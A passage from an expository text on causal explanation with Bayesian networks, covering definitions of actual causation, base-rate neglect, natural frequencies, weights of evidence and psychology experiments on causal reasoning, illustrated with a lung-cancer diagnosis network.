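To apply it, the modeller includes variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either hits. In fact, Billy's rock didn't hit. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle shatters whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

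The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock raised a well-known objection to the 2001 and 2005 versions. An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the coffee of the victim, who drinks it and survives. Hardly anyone would say that the antidote caused the survival, but both versions count it as a cause. They let the modeller set other variables to values they never had, and if the assassin had used the poison, survival would have depended on the antidote.

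Halpern's reply is that the second condition allows variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. The coffee contained no poison, and with that held fixed, the victim survives with or without the antidote. This reply works for this story but not for every variant. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote therefore counts as a cause even under the 2015 version, although the bodyguard only countered a danger he had created.

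Halpern handles this variant by also ranking situations by how normal they are. The modeller may then disregard imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as one in which this assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote in it. Halpern had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations."

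Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, then under the 2015 definition the two together are a cause of the fire, but neither is a cause alone. If the model also has variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning only, the match only or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause. Halpern regards this as a virtue, because someone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire started. It is a limitation for the lung-cancer network, which has no variable for which exposure damaged the cells. If a smoker in polluted air gets cancer, the network can't represent that smoking damaged them before the pollution could.

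Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, extend the definition to any model in which counterfactuals have a meaning. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts the 2015 version and lists several rivals, including one that counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) argues that no leading proposal deserves to be the definition, and notes that some philosophers have given up looking for a single one. Halpern says he knows no way to prove a definition right, so he settles for showing that his is useful.

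### What people want from an explanation

People seem to make causal judgments by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an eye-tracking experiment in which participants watched objects collide and judged what had caused the outcome. Their eyes followed both the real motion and the path an object would have taken without the collision.

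The comparison in a causal explanation is usually narrower than "what if this had not happened?". Philosophers call an explanation contrastive when it answers "why this rather than that?". In 1990, Peter Lipton discussed the example of paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. Suppose Jones has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not. Jones's syphilis explains why he rather than Smith has paresis, even though few people with untreated syphilis get it. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other.

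The same applies to a smoker in clean air who has lung cancer. If we compare her with a non-smoking neighbour who doesn't have it, smoking is the relevant difference because they breathe the same air, even though 97% of smokers in clean air are free of cancer. But if we compare her with her husband, who also smokes, the network contains no difference that could explain why only she has cancer, so whatever separates them belongs to the background variable.

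Explanations are also selective. A full causal history of the cancer would include the invention of cigarettes, but no doctor would mention it. Psychologists have proposed that jurors organise the trial evidence into a causal story and choose a verdict to fit it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as the dominant psychological model of legal decisions.

Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, tested whether people compress what they see this way even when nobody asks for an explanation. In three experiments, participants learned to predict what would happen in unfamiliar physical scenes. Their mistakes fitted the idea that they had built a simplified causal model, keeping the details that mattered for the task, rather than learned a direct link from visible features to outcomes. They misremembered details that were irrelevant to their goal,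 and were unsure what to predict in new situations where those details mattered. The experiments show the drawbacks of compression more directly than its benefits, such as faster learning.

How much detail a causal explanation can leave out depends on what the listener has to decide. Shin and colleagues build on experiments by Kinney and Lombrozo, in which people preferred simpler causal explanations as long as the simpler version kept the information relevant to a decision. "Smoking" may be detailed enough for a patient deciding whether to quit, while a researcher would want to know which chemicals are responsible.

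When an event needed several conditions, people tend to call the abnormal one the cause. Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that we blame a fire on a dropped cigarette and treat the oxygen as a background condition. "Abnormal" can mean forbidden as well as rare. In an experiment that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008, participants read about a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist later has no pen left, and participants were more willing to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

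Halpern's ranking of situations by normality is a formal counterpart of this habit, though he introduced it to repair a definition and offered no new evidence about people. A Bayesian network can show that something is rare, because its tables record frequencies, but it doesn't record what is allowed, such as that an assistant may take a pen and a professor may not. Researchers also haven't settled how people choose which alternatives to imagine. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, no agreed formal or psychological account captures all the subtleties of pre-emption and of outcomes with several sufficient causes.

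### What a probability of 24% leaves out

The 24% probability of cancer for a breathless smoker with a positive X-ray comes entirely from the joint distribution. Two models can have the same joint distribution but differ in causal direction, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, so the 24% figure contains no information about any of these.

| Question about a patient | What an answer needs besides the joint distribution |
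|---|---|
| How probable is cancer, given the findings? | Nothing |
| What would happen to the risk if people like this stopped smoking? | A graph whose arrows represent causes |
| Would this patient have escaped cancer as a non-smoker? | Equations with background variables, or a range instead of a single answer |
| Did smoking cause this particular cancer? | All of that, plus variables for how the cancer arose and a definition of actual causation |
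| Why does she have cancer when he doesn't, and which cause is worth mentioning? | The comparison the questioner has in mind, what they need to decide, and what counts as normal |

The last row asks for things that even a complete structural model lacks, since they depend on who is asking.

The amount by which a finding changes a probability does not show whether the finding is a cause. On its own, a positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer more than smoking does, so it is stronger evidence that the patient has cancer, but it did not help cause the disease. If a program lists her three findings next to "24%", the list does not show that smoking is a possible cause of a tumour, while the breathlessness and the positive X-ray are possible effects of one.

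## Why the output probability is easy to misread

A doctor who wants only a probability, not a causal explanation, can still misread the network's output. Lung cancer produces a positive X-ray 90% of the time, yet when the doctor enters only a positive X-ray, the network gives a 5% probability of cancer. Someone seeing this for the first time might reasonably suspect a bug.

### How 90% becomes 5%

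The 90% is the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer, while the 5% is the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray. Of 10,000 people in the model, about 116 have lung cancer, and about 105 of those have a positive X-ray. The other 9,884 don't have cancer, but 20% of them, or about 1,977, also have a positive X-ray. So about 2,082 people have a positive X-ray, and about 105 of them, or 5%, have cancer.

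Psychologists call the prior probability of a disease, here 1.16%, its base rate. Base-rate neglect means judging a probability from the evidence alone.

The best-known medical example comes from *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982), a study of how physicians interpret mammograms, the X-rays used to detect breast cancer. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Eddy told American physicians that 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. He then asked how probable cancer is after a positive mammogram. About 95 out of 100 physicians said roughly 75%. The correct answer is 7.8%. Eddy's sample was informal, but psychologists have since reproduced the error many times.

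A Bayesian network's calculation always includes the base rate, but readers can still misjudge the result. A doctor who expects something near 90% may dismiss a correct 5%. Another may remember that lung cancer is rare and lower the 5% further, which counts the base rate twice.

The base rate also has to fit the patient. Suppose a clinic X-rays only people whose history looks suspicious for reasons that the network has no variables for, and 10% of them have cancer. A patient there with a positive X-ray has a 33% probability of cancer, so a doctor at the clinic would be right to think 5% is far too low for those patients.

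### Counts instead of percentages

The breakdown of 10,000 people above uses natural frequencies, which are counts made by dividing one group into smaller and smaller ones. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested whether such counts help. They gave 15 problems, including the mammogram problem, to 60 University of Salzburg students who did not know Bayes' rule. Each problem had four versions, which used either percentages or counts and gave either the usual three figures or just two (how many people test positive, and how many both test positive and have the disease). An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method.

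| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Percentages, three figures | 16% |
| Percentages, two figures | 28% |
| Counts, three figures | 46% |
| Counts, two figures | 50% |

The arithmetic is easier with counts. Out of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and a positive mammogram, and 95 have a positive mammogram without cancer, so the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is 8 / (8 + 95). The base rate needs no separate step because the counts already include it.

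When the problem was stated as three percentages, 99 of 433 answers were within five points of the test's success rate in people with the disease, while 69 were correct. In the lung X-ray example, that mistake gives 90%. Some students subtracted the false-alarm rate from the success rate, which would give 70%. Others multiplied the base rate by the success rate, which would give 1%. This last mistake uses the base rate but leaves out the false alarms, so reminding people about base rates would not correct it.

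Changing the wording from "the probability is 1%" to "1% of women" doesn't help. In a second study, 15 students gave 66 correct answers out of 540 with the first wording and 60 out of 540 with the second. The benefit comes from dividing up a single imagined group.

Counts also help physicians. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians gave correct answers 46% of the time with counts, and that counts helped in all four diagnostic tasks. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports that 16 of 24 physicians found the right answer with natural frequencies, compared with 1 of 24 with conditional probabilities.

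Later work makes the effect look smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, tried to reconcile twenty years of such experiments. Their meta-analysis, published in full in 2017, found average success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, a sixfold improvement that still leaves about three-quarters of people with the wrong answer. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 college students, found that the benefit went mainly to those who were already good with numbers.

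In all these experiments, people had to work out the answer themselves. Someone using a Bayesian network already has the answer and only needs to see why it is reasonable, which is presumably easier. So showing counts beside a network's output would probably help more than these results suggest, though the experiments didn't test this directly.

### A cause for the false alarms

Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a different remedy in 2007. They argued that people reason by building a causal model and fitting the numbers into it. In the mammogram problem, cancer causes positive results, but the problem gives no cause for false alarms, so people don't know where the false-alarm rate fits in their model.

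*When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* (McNair and Feeney, 2014) summarises the two experiments that tested this on the mammogram problem. In the second, all participants read that 1% of women have breast cancer and that 80% of those test positive. One group also read that 15% of women without cancer test positive. The other read that 30% of women have a benign cyst and that half of those test positive, which again makes 15%. About 15% of the first group gave the right answer, compared with about 45% of the second. In a simpler version, the figures were about 25% and 45%. In both experiments, about 30% of answers neglected the base rate when cysts weren't mentioned, compared with under 10% when they were.

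Ambuehl and colleagues cite this result as a sign that people may do badly on such problems because the problems lack a coherent causal story. In follow-up work, McNair and Feeney gave 64 people a wider range of problems while keeping their memory busy with a second task. Mentioning another cause did not increase correct answers, although there was some evidence that it reduced base-rate neglect. In two further experiments without the second task, it did increase correct answers, but fewer people answered correctly than in the original study. McNair and Feeney suggest that the groups of participants may have differed in how well they reason with statistics.

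They also point out a flaw in the original comparison. The group that read about cysts received four figures instead of three, so the cause was not the only difference between the groups. In their own experiments, they gave both groups the same figures.

Like the version without cysts, the lung-cancer network has no variable for the causes of false alarms. If a modeler added a variable for old lung scars, the probability of cancer after a positive X-ray could stay at 5%, but a reader would have an explanation for the other positive results.

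### How much did the X-ray matter?

A natural follow-up question is how much each finding contributed. Take the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, whose probability of cancer is 24.4%. The contribution of the X-ray depends on what the doctor entered before it:

| Already entered | Before the X-ray | After the X-ray | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.9 |
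| Breathlessness | 2.5% | 10.3% | 7.8 |
| Smoking | 3.2% | 12.9% | 9.7 |
| Smoking and breathlessness | 6.7% | 24.4% | 17.7 |

The final probability is 24.4% regardless of the order in which the doctor enters the three findings, but the order changes how much each finding appears to contribute. In a program that shows the probability after each entry, the X-ray would look minor if the doctor entered it first and decisive if the doctor entered it last.

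This happens because evidence multiplies odds instead of adding to probabilities. The odds of cancer are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. A positive X-ray multiplies them by 4.5, its likelihood ratio, in every row of the table. The odds go from 0.012 to 0.053 with nothing else known, and from 0.072 to 0.322 for the breathless smoker. Multiplying very small odds by 4.5 adds few percentage points. The same X-ray would add 36 points to a probability of 32%, which is the most it can add, but less than one point to a probability of 99%.

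Measuring each finding's effect without regard to order doesn't solve the problem. Entered alone, the X-ray, smoking and breathlessness add 3.9, 2.0 and 1.3 points respectively, or 7.2 in total. Removing only the X-ray, smoking or breathlessness from the complete set lowers the probability by 17.7, 14.1 or 11.4 points respectively, which sum to 43.2. The actual rise was 23.2 points, so the first total is less than a third of it and the second is nearly twice as large. Averaging each finding's contribution over all six possible orders gives the right total, with 10.1 points for the X-ray. But this is a convention for dividing the rise among the findings, and the X-ray's share would change if the doctor entered a fourth relevant finding.

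A finding's effect is more consistent when measured as a multiplier on the odds of cancer. Smoking multiplies the odds by 2.8, breathlessness by 2.2 and the X-ray by 4.5, in any order, and the logarithms of these multipliers can serve as weights that add up. This works because the three findings are independent of one another once the patient's cancer status is known. But a finding doesn't always have one fixed weight. Smoking and air quality are both causes of cancer, and smoking multiplies the odds by 3.2 if the doctor already knows that the air is clean, but by only 1.8 if the doctor knows that it is polluted.

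Changes in probability are also easy to misread when they are given as percentages. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) reproduces a screen from an older explanation method, on which the probability that a patient does not have bronchitis rises from 55.0% to 80.7%. The screen labels this "25.7% INCREASED", but the rise is 25.7 percentage points, or 47% in relative terms. The probability that the patient does have bronchitis falls from 45.0% to 19.3%, a relative decrease of 57%. Another explanation in the paper's survey avoids this ambiguity by giving the probabilities before and after the change.

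People seem to find the size of a change in probability harder to judge than its direction. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, gave participants the evidence in a child-abuse case one piece at a time and asked for new probabilities after each piece. Overall, participants revised their probabilities in the right direction but misjudged how strong the evidence was.

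### Words in place of numbers

Some programs describe the result in words instead of numbers. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives a sample explanation for a patient who has an abnormal X-ray but not tuberculosis. It concludes, "we infer that the patient has lung cancer (strong inference)". The example uses the variables of the Asia network, and with that network's usual probability tables, these findings raise the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 53%. "Strong" is a fair description of that rise, but a reader could easily take it to describe the diagnosis, which is only slightly more likely than not. A later method, which Babakov and colleagues showed to their lay participants, words the same step as "strongly more likely". This is clearer if the reader notices that "more" refers to a change in probability.

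Readers also differ over what words for probability mean. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, wrote in 1964 about an official estimate that had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A fixed verbal scale assigns each word a range of probabilities. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The scale makes writers consistent, but readers may still interpret the words differently. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that printing the range beside the word helped more than providing a table of definitions.

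Fixed scales also lose detail that a decision may need. On the climate panel's scale, cancer is "unlikely" both for a patient with a 15% probability and for one with 24%, but a clinic that orders biopsies at 20% or above would order one only for the second patient.

The problem of order also affects phrases for changes in probability, such as "slightly more likely". In 1989 Christopher Elsaesser and Max Henrion asked people to choose phrases for various changes. A rule based on the difference in percentage points fitted the choices better than one based on the ratio of the probabilities or of the odds. People who follow such a rule would use a weaker phrase for the X-ray if it came first than if it came last. A program that bases its phrases on the likelihood ratio would print the same one both times, and some readers would misunderstand it.

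Describing probabilities in words doesn't necessarily impair reasoning. Shengelia and Lagnado cite an experiment in which people given terms such as "rarely" and "frequently" drew much the same conclusions about causes as the numbers would support. It is probably safest to print both words and numbers, as Druzdzel's method does for table entries.

### How well founded the tables are

The 24.4% would look the same whether the tables came from 50,000 patient records or from one expert's guesses on a busy afternoon. The sensitivity analysis that tested the biopsy decision also works for the probability itself. If x is the X-ray's false-alarm rate, the breathless smoker's probability of cancer is

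P(cancer | findings) = 0.0187 / (0.0187 + 0.2904x).

The answer is 24.4% when the false-alarm rate x is 0.20, 39% when it is 0.10, and 18% when it is 0.30. The X-ray's success rate in people with cancer matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% with x at 0.20 reduces the answer only to 22%. The cancer risk for non-smokers doesn't affect this patient's answer. Someone who can check only some of the table entries should therefore start with the false-alarm rate.

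Changing one entry at a time can miss the combined effect of several errors. A credal network can account for this effect because it replaces single probabilities with sets of possible values, most simply intervals. Suppose the experts will say only that the cancer risk for smokers in clean air is 2–4%, that the X-ray detects 85–95% of cancers and that its false-alarm rate is 15–25%. If the other entries stay the same, the breathless smoker's probability of cancer lies between 15% and 37%.

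Computing such bounds is NP-hard in general, and the interval doesn't show which values inside it are more plausible. The interval can also be too wide to act on. Here it contains the clinic's 20% threshold for a biopsy, so the doctor would have to find better figures or decide on other grounds.

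## How people reason about causes, compared with the network

A reader may trust the network's tables and read the probability correctly, yet still draw a different conclusion from the same finding. Psychologists have studied such differences for decades. They teach people a small set of causes and effects, ask them for probabilities, and compare their answers with the probabilities that a causal Bayesian network computes.

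### What people get right

People and the network agree much of the time. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, lists several things people do well. They pay attention to which way an arrow points. They know that an intervention changes a variable's effects but not its causes, so few would think tampering with an X-ray film could give someone cancer. When they learn from data, they allow for other causes of the same effect, and they use the order of events to work out which is the cause. By the age of four, children's reasoning already fits causal models better than it fits simple association.

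### Two persistent departures

In the lung-cancer network, the X-ray result is irrelevant to breathlessness once a doctor knows that the patient has cancer. People who answer questions of this form usually still say that a patient with a positive X-ray is more likely to be breathless. Psychologists call this a Markov violation because the Markov condition makes the X-ray result irrelevant.

The other departure is weak explaining away. When people find one cause of an observed effect, they lower the probability of the other causes too little, or not at all.

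One possible explanation is that most experiments only described the causes in words. A participant who reads that X causes Y and Y causes Z can't tell how strong the links are, or whether X also affects Z directly. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) therefore had 51 students at the University of Chicago learn about invented physiological systems from examples. Each system had three variables, which could be high or low. For each system, the students saw a diagram with arrows and then 32 cases, one at a time. They earned eight cents for every correct answer.

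| What the students knew | Correct probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: middle variable high, other end high | 75% | 78% |
| Chain: middle variable high, other end low | 75% | 59% |
| Common cause high, other effect high | 75% | 77% |
| Common cause high, other effect low | 75% | 65% |
| Common effect high, other cause high | 60% | 70% |
| Common effect high, other cause unknown | 71% | 59% |
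| Common effect high, other cause low | 100% | 69% |

The students always judged how probable it was that the remaining variable was high. In the first four rows, the other end of the chain, or the other effect, should have made no difference, but 44 of the 51 students leaned the same way across such questions. The last three rows should show explaining away, but they don't. In the cases the students saw, the effect was never high unless at least one cause was high, so if the effect was high and one cause was not, the other cause had to be. The students put the probability of that at 69%, about the same as when the first cause was high.

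The students had used the data. In another version with more extreme probabilities, their judgments shifted accordingly, and explaining away became stronger but was still too weak.

In 2017, Rehder and Michael Waldmann compared people who only read descriptions of causal relations with people who saw samples of data showing the resulting correlations. Those who had only the descriptions departed further from the network's answers. This is surprising because a description states the causal structure outright. Rehder and Waldmann attribute the errors to a "rich-get-richer" principle: the more variables are present, the more likely people think it is that the rest are present too. Someone who looks at the graph of a Bayesian network without seeing any cases is in much the same position as the participants who had only descriptions.

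### The mutation sampler

In 2020 Zachary Davis and Rehder proposed a model, the mutation sampler, that produces both errors from a single procedure. It assumes that people imagine possible states of the whole system and count them, much as a program estimates a probability by sampling:

1. Start from a state that looks typical. If every cause promotes its effect, this means everything present or everything absent.
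2. Imagine changing one variable.
3. If the new state is at least as probable as the old one, move to it. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the new state's probability divided by the old one's.
4. Count the state you are now in, even if you didn't move, and go back to step 2.
5. After a dozen or so states, stop. Among the counted states that match what you know, find the share in which the target variable is present. If none match, answer 50%.

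Typical states make up too large a share of the counts when there are few repetitions, but over thousands of repetitions the counts would approach the network's probabilities and the errors would disappear.

In Rottman and Hastie's common-cause example, the cause and both effects were high in 9 of the 32 cases. The cause was also high in three cases with only the first effect low, three with only the second low, and one with both low. The other 16 were mirror images, with the cause low. Because 3 is a third of 9, the sampler accepts a proposed change to one effect from the all-high state a third of the time. Suppose each person counts eight states, including the starting one, and half the people start from all-high and half from all-low. Across many such people, the all-high state gets 33% of the counts, compared with 28% of the original cases, and the state with only the first effect low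 gets 7%, compared with 9%. The probability that the first effect is high, given that the cause and the second effect are high, therefore rises from 75% to 82%.

When the second effect is low, neither typical state matches, and the pooled counts still give 75%. But many people will not reach a matching state, and their answers of 50% pull the average down toward the students' 65%.

The same eight states weaken explaining away. In the common-effect network, when the effect and one cause are high, they put the probability that the other cause is high at 68% instead of 60%, because the all-high state is again over-represented. When the effect is high but the first cause is low, anyone who reaches a matching state correctly answers 100%, and everyone else answers 50%.

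Davis and Rehder showed that, for the same small number of samples, starting from a typical state generally gives more accurate answers than starting elsewhere. On this account, the strategy causes a few systematic errors but makes people's answers more accurate overall.

### Making the errors disappear

If typical states cause Markov violations, a system without a typical state should not produce them. Rehder's 2025 experiment tested this on 112 students at New York University. In one version, low interest rates caused both small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and each of these caused low or high job mobility, depending on the condition. For half the students, the cause in all four links made its effect more likely. For the others, one of the last two links was inhibitory, meaning the cause made its effect less likely.

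With one inhibitory link, no state satisfies all four links. If everything upstream is present, one route promotes the final effect and the other prevents it. The sampler then has no favoured starting point, so Rehder predicted that the violations would vanish. He tested whether students who knew the state of the first cause would treat its two effects as independent of each other. With four promoting links, the average violation was 9.6 percentage points. With one inhibitory link, it was only about 2.5 points in size, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

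This prediction is impressive because more than a dozen earlier studies had found such violations, but it is weaker evidence for the details of the sampler. In the inhibitory conditions, a sampler with typical starting states that took about twice as many samples fitted the answers almost as well as one without such starting states. The ordinary Bayesian network fitted slightly better than either, after allowing for its smaller number of adjustable parameters.

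The inconsistency of people's answers also favours sampling. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, disguised the same question in 20 ways, for example by changing the subject from weather to economics. Two answers by the same person to the same question typically differed by 11 to 14 percentage points. Random sampling would produce such inconsistency, and a version of the mutation sampler fitted the spread of answers better than rival models.

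The theory has had more trouble explaining the effects of time pressure. Less time should mean fewer samples and so larger errors. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question, after showing them the same mix of cases that Rottman and Hastie had used. Shorter deadlines made answers less accurate overall. In the first experiment, the average error was 14.5 points at 6 seconds and 12.6 at 20. But neither Markov violations nor weak explaining away changed with the deadline, and a second experiment gave the same result.

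The extra inaccuracy seems to have come from conservatism, the habit of giving answers too close to 50%. People were less confident when they gave conservative answers, but mostly not when they made the two causal errors.

The experimenters excluded 35 of the 78 participants from these results because their answers were no better on average than saying "50%" every time. The remaining participants' results count against the idea that the errors are slips that more time would correct. The sampler could still describe how people reason if they stop after a dozen or so states however long they have, but that would need a separate test.

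### Are they errors at all?

A person's answer can differ from the network's and still be correct if the network is inaccurate. In the lung-cancer network, cancer is either true or false, but real tumours differ in size. Suppose half of the cancers are large, with a 98% chance of a positive X-ray and a 90% chance of breathlessness, and half are small, with chances of 82% and 40%. The averages are still 90% and 65%, as in the network's tables. But among patients with cancer, 67% of those with a positive X-ray would be breathless, compared with 45% of those with a negative one. A doctor would then be right to treat the X-ray result and breathlessness as related in these patients, even though the network treats them as independent once cancer is known.

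People do seem to fill in such details. In 2013 Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman found that participants violated the Markov condition more often when the links in a system shared a mechanism than when they worked through different ones. A shared mechanism is a good reason to suspect a hidden variable like tumour size.

Hidden variables probably don't account for everything. Rottman and Hastie's students saw 32 cases in which the supposedly irrelevant variable made exactly no difference, and they still used it, though 32 cases may be too few to override a reasonable suspicion of a hidden variable. Rehder's experiment is harder to explain this way. The inhibitory link came after the two effects that students were judging, and the links from their common cause were the same in every condition. If students had assumed a hidden mechanism behind those links, it should have produced violations in every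 condition too.

A similar dispute concerns explaining away. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) told 50 people about three kinds of mosquito that carry an invented disease, Ling fever. If each infected bite causes the fever independently, then finding one kind of bite on a patient with the fever makes another kind less likely. But people might assume that the bites reinforce each other, which should make the drop smaller. Cruz and colleagues concluded that this assumption may partly explain why people's estimates drop less than the network's. They also suggested that people ignore a change when the correct amount is too small to mean anything to them.

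That second suggestion makes sense for some calculations. For example, after a positive X-ray, learning that pollution is high barely changes the probability of smoking, so a reader can safely ignore the change. But the suggestion can't explain Rottman and Hastie's result, where the correct answers differed by 40 points and the students' answers differed by only one.

### When a causal diagram makes decisions worse

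All these experiments used invented or unfamiliar systems so that participants could not draw on what they already knew. People who use a Bayesian network at work usually know the subject well, and that knowledge can make causal information harder to use.

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 Americans what a new student should do to avoid gaining weight. The options were a walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. Some people also saw a small diagram of the causes of body weight, or the same information as text. Both made them less likely to choose the correct answer, the diet. In a second experiment, on type 2 diabetes, a diagram helped people who did not have the disease. People who had it seemed to do worse with the diagram, but there were only 23 of them and the drop could easily be chance.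 In a third experiment, the diagrams lowered people's confidence about weight and raised it about diabetes.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, found the same harm in 337 people who answered questions about health and retirement savings. The participants' written explanations suggest this happened because they mixed the diagram with their own views about side effects, their preferences, and how easy each option would be. People who relied only on the diagram did better, but the study was exploratory and did not check whether anyone's prior beliefs were true.

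*Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) found that a diagram helped when it showed only the causal paths relevant to the question. The larger, full diagrams neither helped nor harmed.

| Study and subject | No information | Full diagram | Relevant paths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, weight | 88.8% | 80.1% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, diabetes (people without it) | 69.9% | 86.6% | – |
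| Kleinberg and colleagues, health and savings | 61.6% | 50.1% | – |
| Kleinberg and Marsh, weight | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% |
| Kleinberg and Marsh, twelve other subjects | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% |

Highlighting the relevant paths in orange within the full diagram also raised the share of correct choices on the twelve subjects from 65% to 81%. In a later experiment, adding even a little irrelevant information to the small diagrams made decisions worse.

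Part of this benefit is almost guaranteed, because the small diagrams contained only the causes that pointed to the correct answer. The diagrams could also steer people toward a less effective choice. One question involved a chain from food advertisements to diet to weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people chose to improve the diet, which is the direct cause. With the small diagram, only 55% did, and 44% chose to skip the advertisements, although a change further back in a chain of uncertain links is less likely to affect the outcome.

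None of these diagrams included probabilities or computed an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about Bayesian networks. Still, they make it doubtful that showing an experienced doctor the whole graph will help with a particular decision.

### Which steps a reader will resist

In the lung-cancer network, readers should have little trouble accepting that smoking or a positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer. The experiments suggest they are more likely to resist the steps below, which all concern a patient who definitely has cancer.

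| New information | What the network concludes | What a reader will tend to think |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray is negative | Breathlessness stays at 65% | Breathlessness is less likely |
| The patient smokes | A positive X-ray stays at 90% | A positive X-ray is more likely |
| The air is polluted | Smoking falls from 82.5% to 51.7% | Smoking is about as likely as before, or more so |
| The air is clean | Smoking rises from 82.5% to 92.8% | Smoking is about as likely as before, or less so |

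The last column was predicted from experiments on other systems, not measured. Readers may also doubt very high or low probabilities, particularly when they are unsure how to work them out. For instance, when a negative X-ray is the only evidence, the network gives cancer a probability of 0.15%, and a reader whose estimates tend towards 50% will find that too low.

The objection that learning about pollution shouldn't change the probability of smoking is the most likely to be a mistake, because the correct change is large and the cancer table shows why it occurs. An objection to the first row is more reasonable, because the reader may be thinking of something like tumour size. Records of patients with confirmed cancer could settle this. If those with negative X-rays are breathless as often as those with positive ones, the network is right. If they are breathless less often, it lacks an arrow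 or a variable.

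## Methods for explaining how the network reached its answer

A reader who doubts a network's conclusion will want to know which findings produced it and how. Several algorithms generate such explanations automatically. One patient's case shows how much they differ. Smoking, a positive X-ray and breathlessness together raise this patient's probability of lung cancer from 1.2% to 24.4%.

### Weights of evidence

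The shortest explanation lists how strongly each finding counts. I. J. Good's weight of evidence is the logarithm of a finding's likelihood ratio. Likelihood ratios multiply the odds, so their logarithms add:

log of the posterior odds = log of the prior odds + the sum of the weights.

| | Odds or multiplier | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of cancer | 0.0118 | −4.442 |
| Smoking | × 2.81 | +1.033 |
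| Positive X-ray | × 4.50 | +1.504 |
| Breathlessness | × 2.17 | +0.773 |
| Posterior odds of cancer | 0.322 | −1.132 |

Odds of 0.322 correspond to a probability of 24.4%. The X-ray supplies a little under half of the total weight. The list needs to include the prior because the three weights look impressive on their own, and a reader who saw only them couldn't tell that the patient probably doesn't have cancer.

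The weights can be added here because the findings are independent of each other once we know whether cancer is present. *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule that each likelihood ratio must take into account all the findings already counted.

Simply adding the weights does not work when two causes share an effect. On its own, smoking multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.81, and high pollution multiplies them by 2.54. Adding the two weights would give a smoker in polluted air a 7.7% probability of cancer, but the probability in the table is 5%.

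The error can be far larger. Timmer and colleagues use a small criminal case in which a suspect's DNA matches a trace from the crime scene. The match is certain if the suspect committed the crime or has an identical twin, and otherwise has a probability of one in a million. In this model, one person in a hundred has an identical twin.

| What the court knows about a twin | The match multiplies the odds of guilt by | Weight |
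|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 4.6 |
| The suspect has a twin | 1 | 0 |
| The suspect has no twin | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

Without the match, having a twin is irrelevant to guilt, so it has a weight of zero. Adding the separate weights of the match and the twin therefore gives 4.6, which would raise the probability of guilt from 3.5% to 78%. The correct total is zero, because a twin accounts for the match completely.

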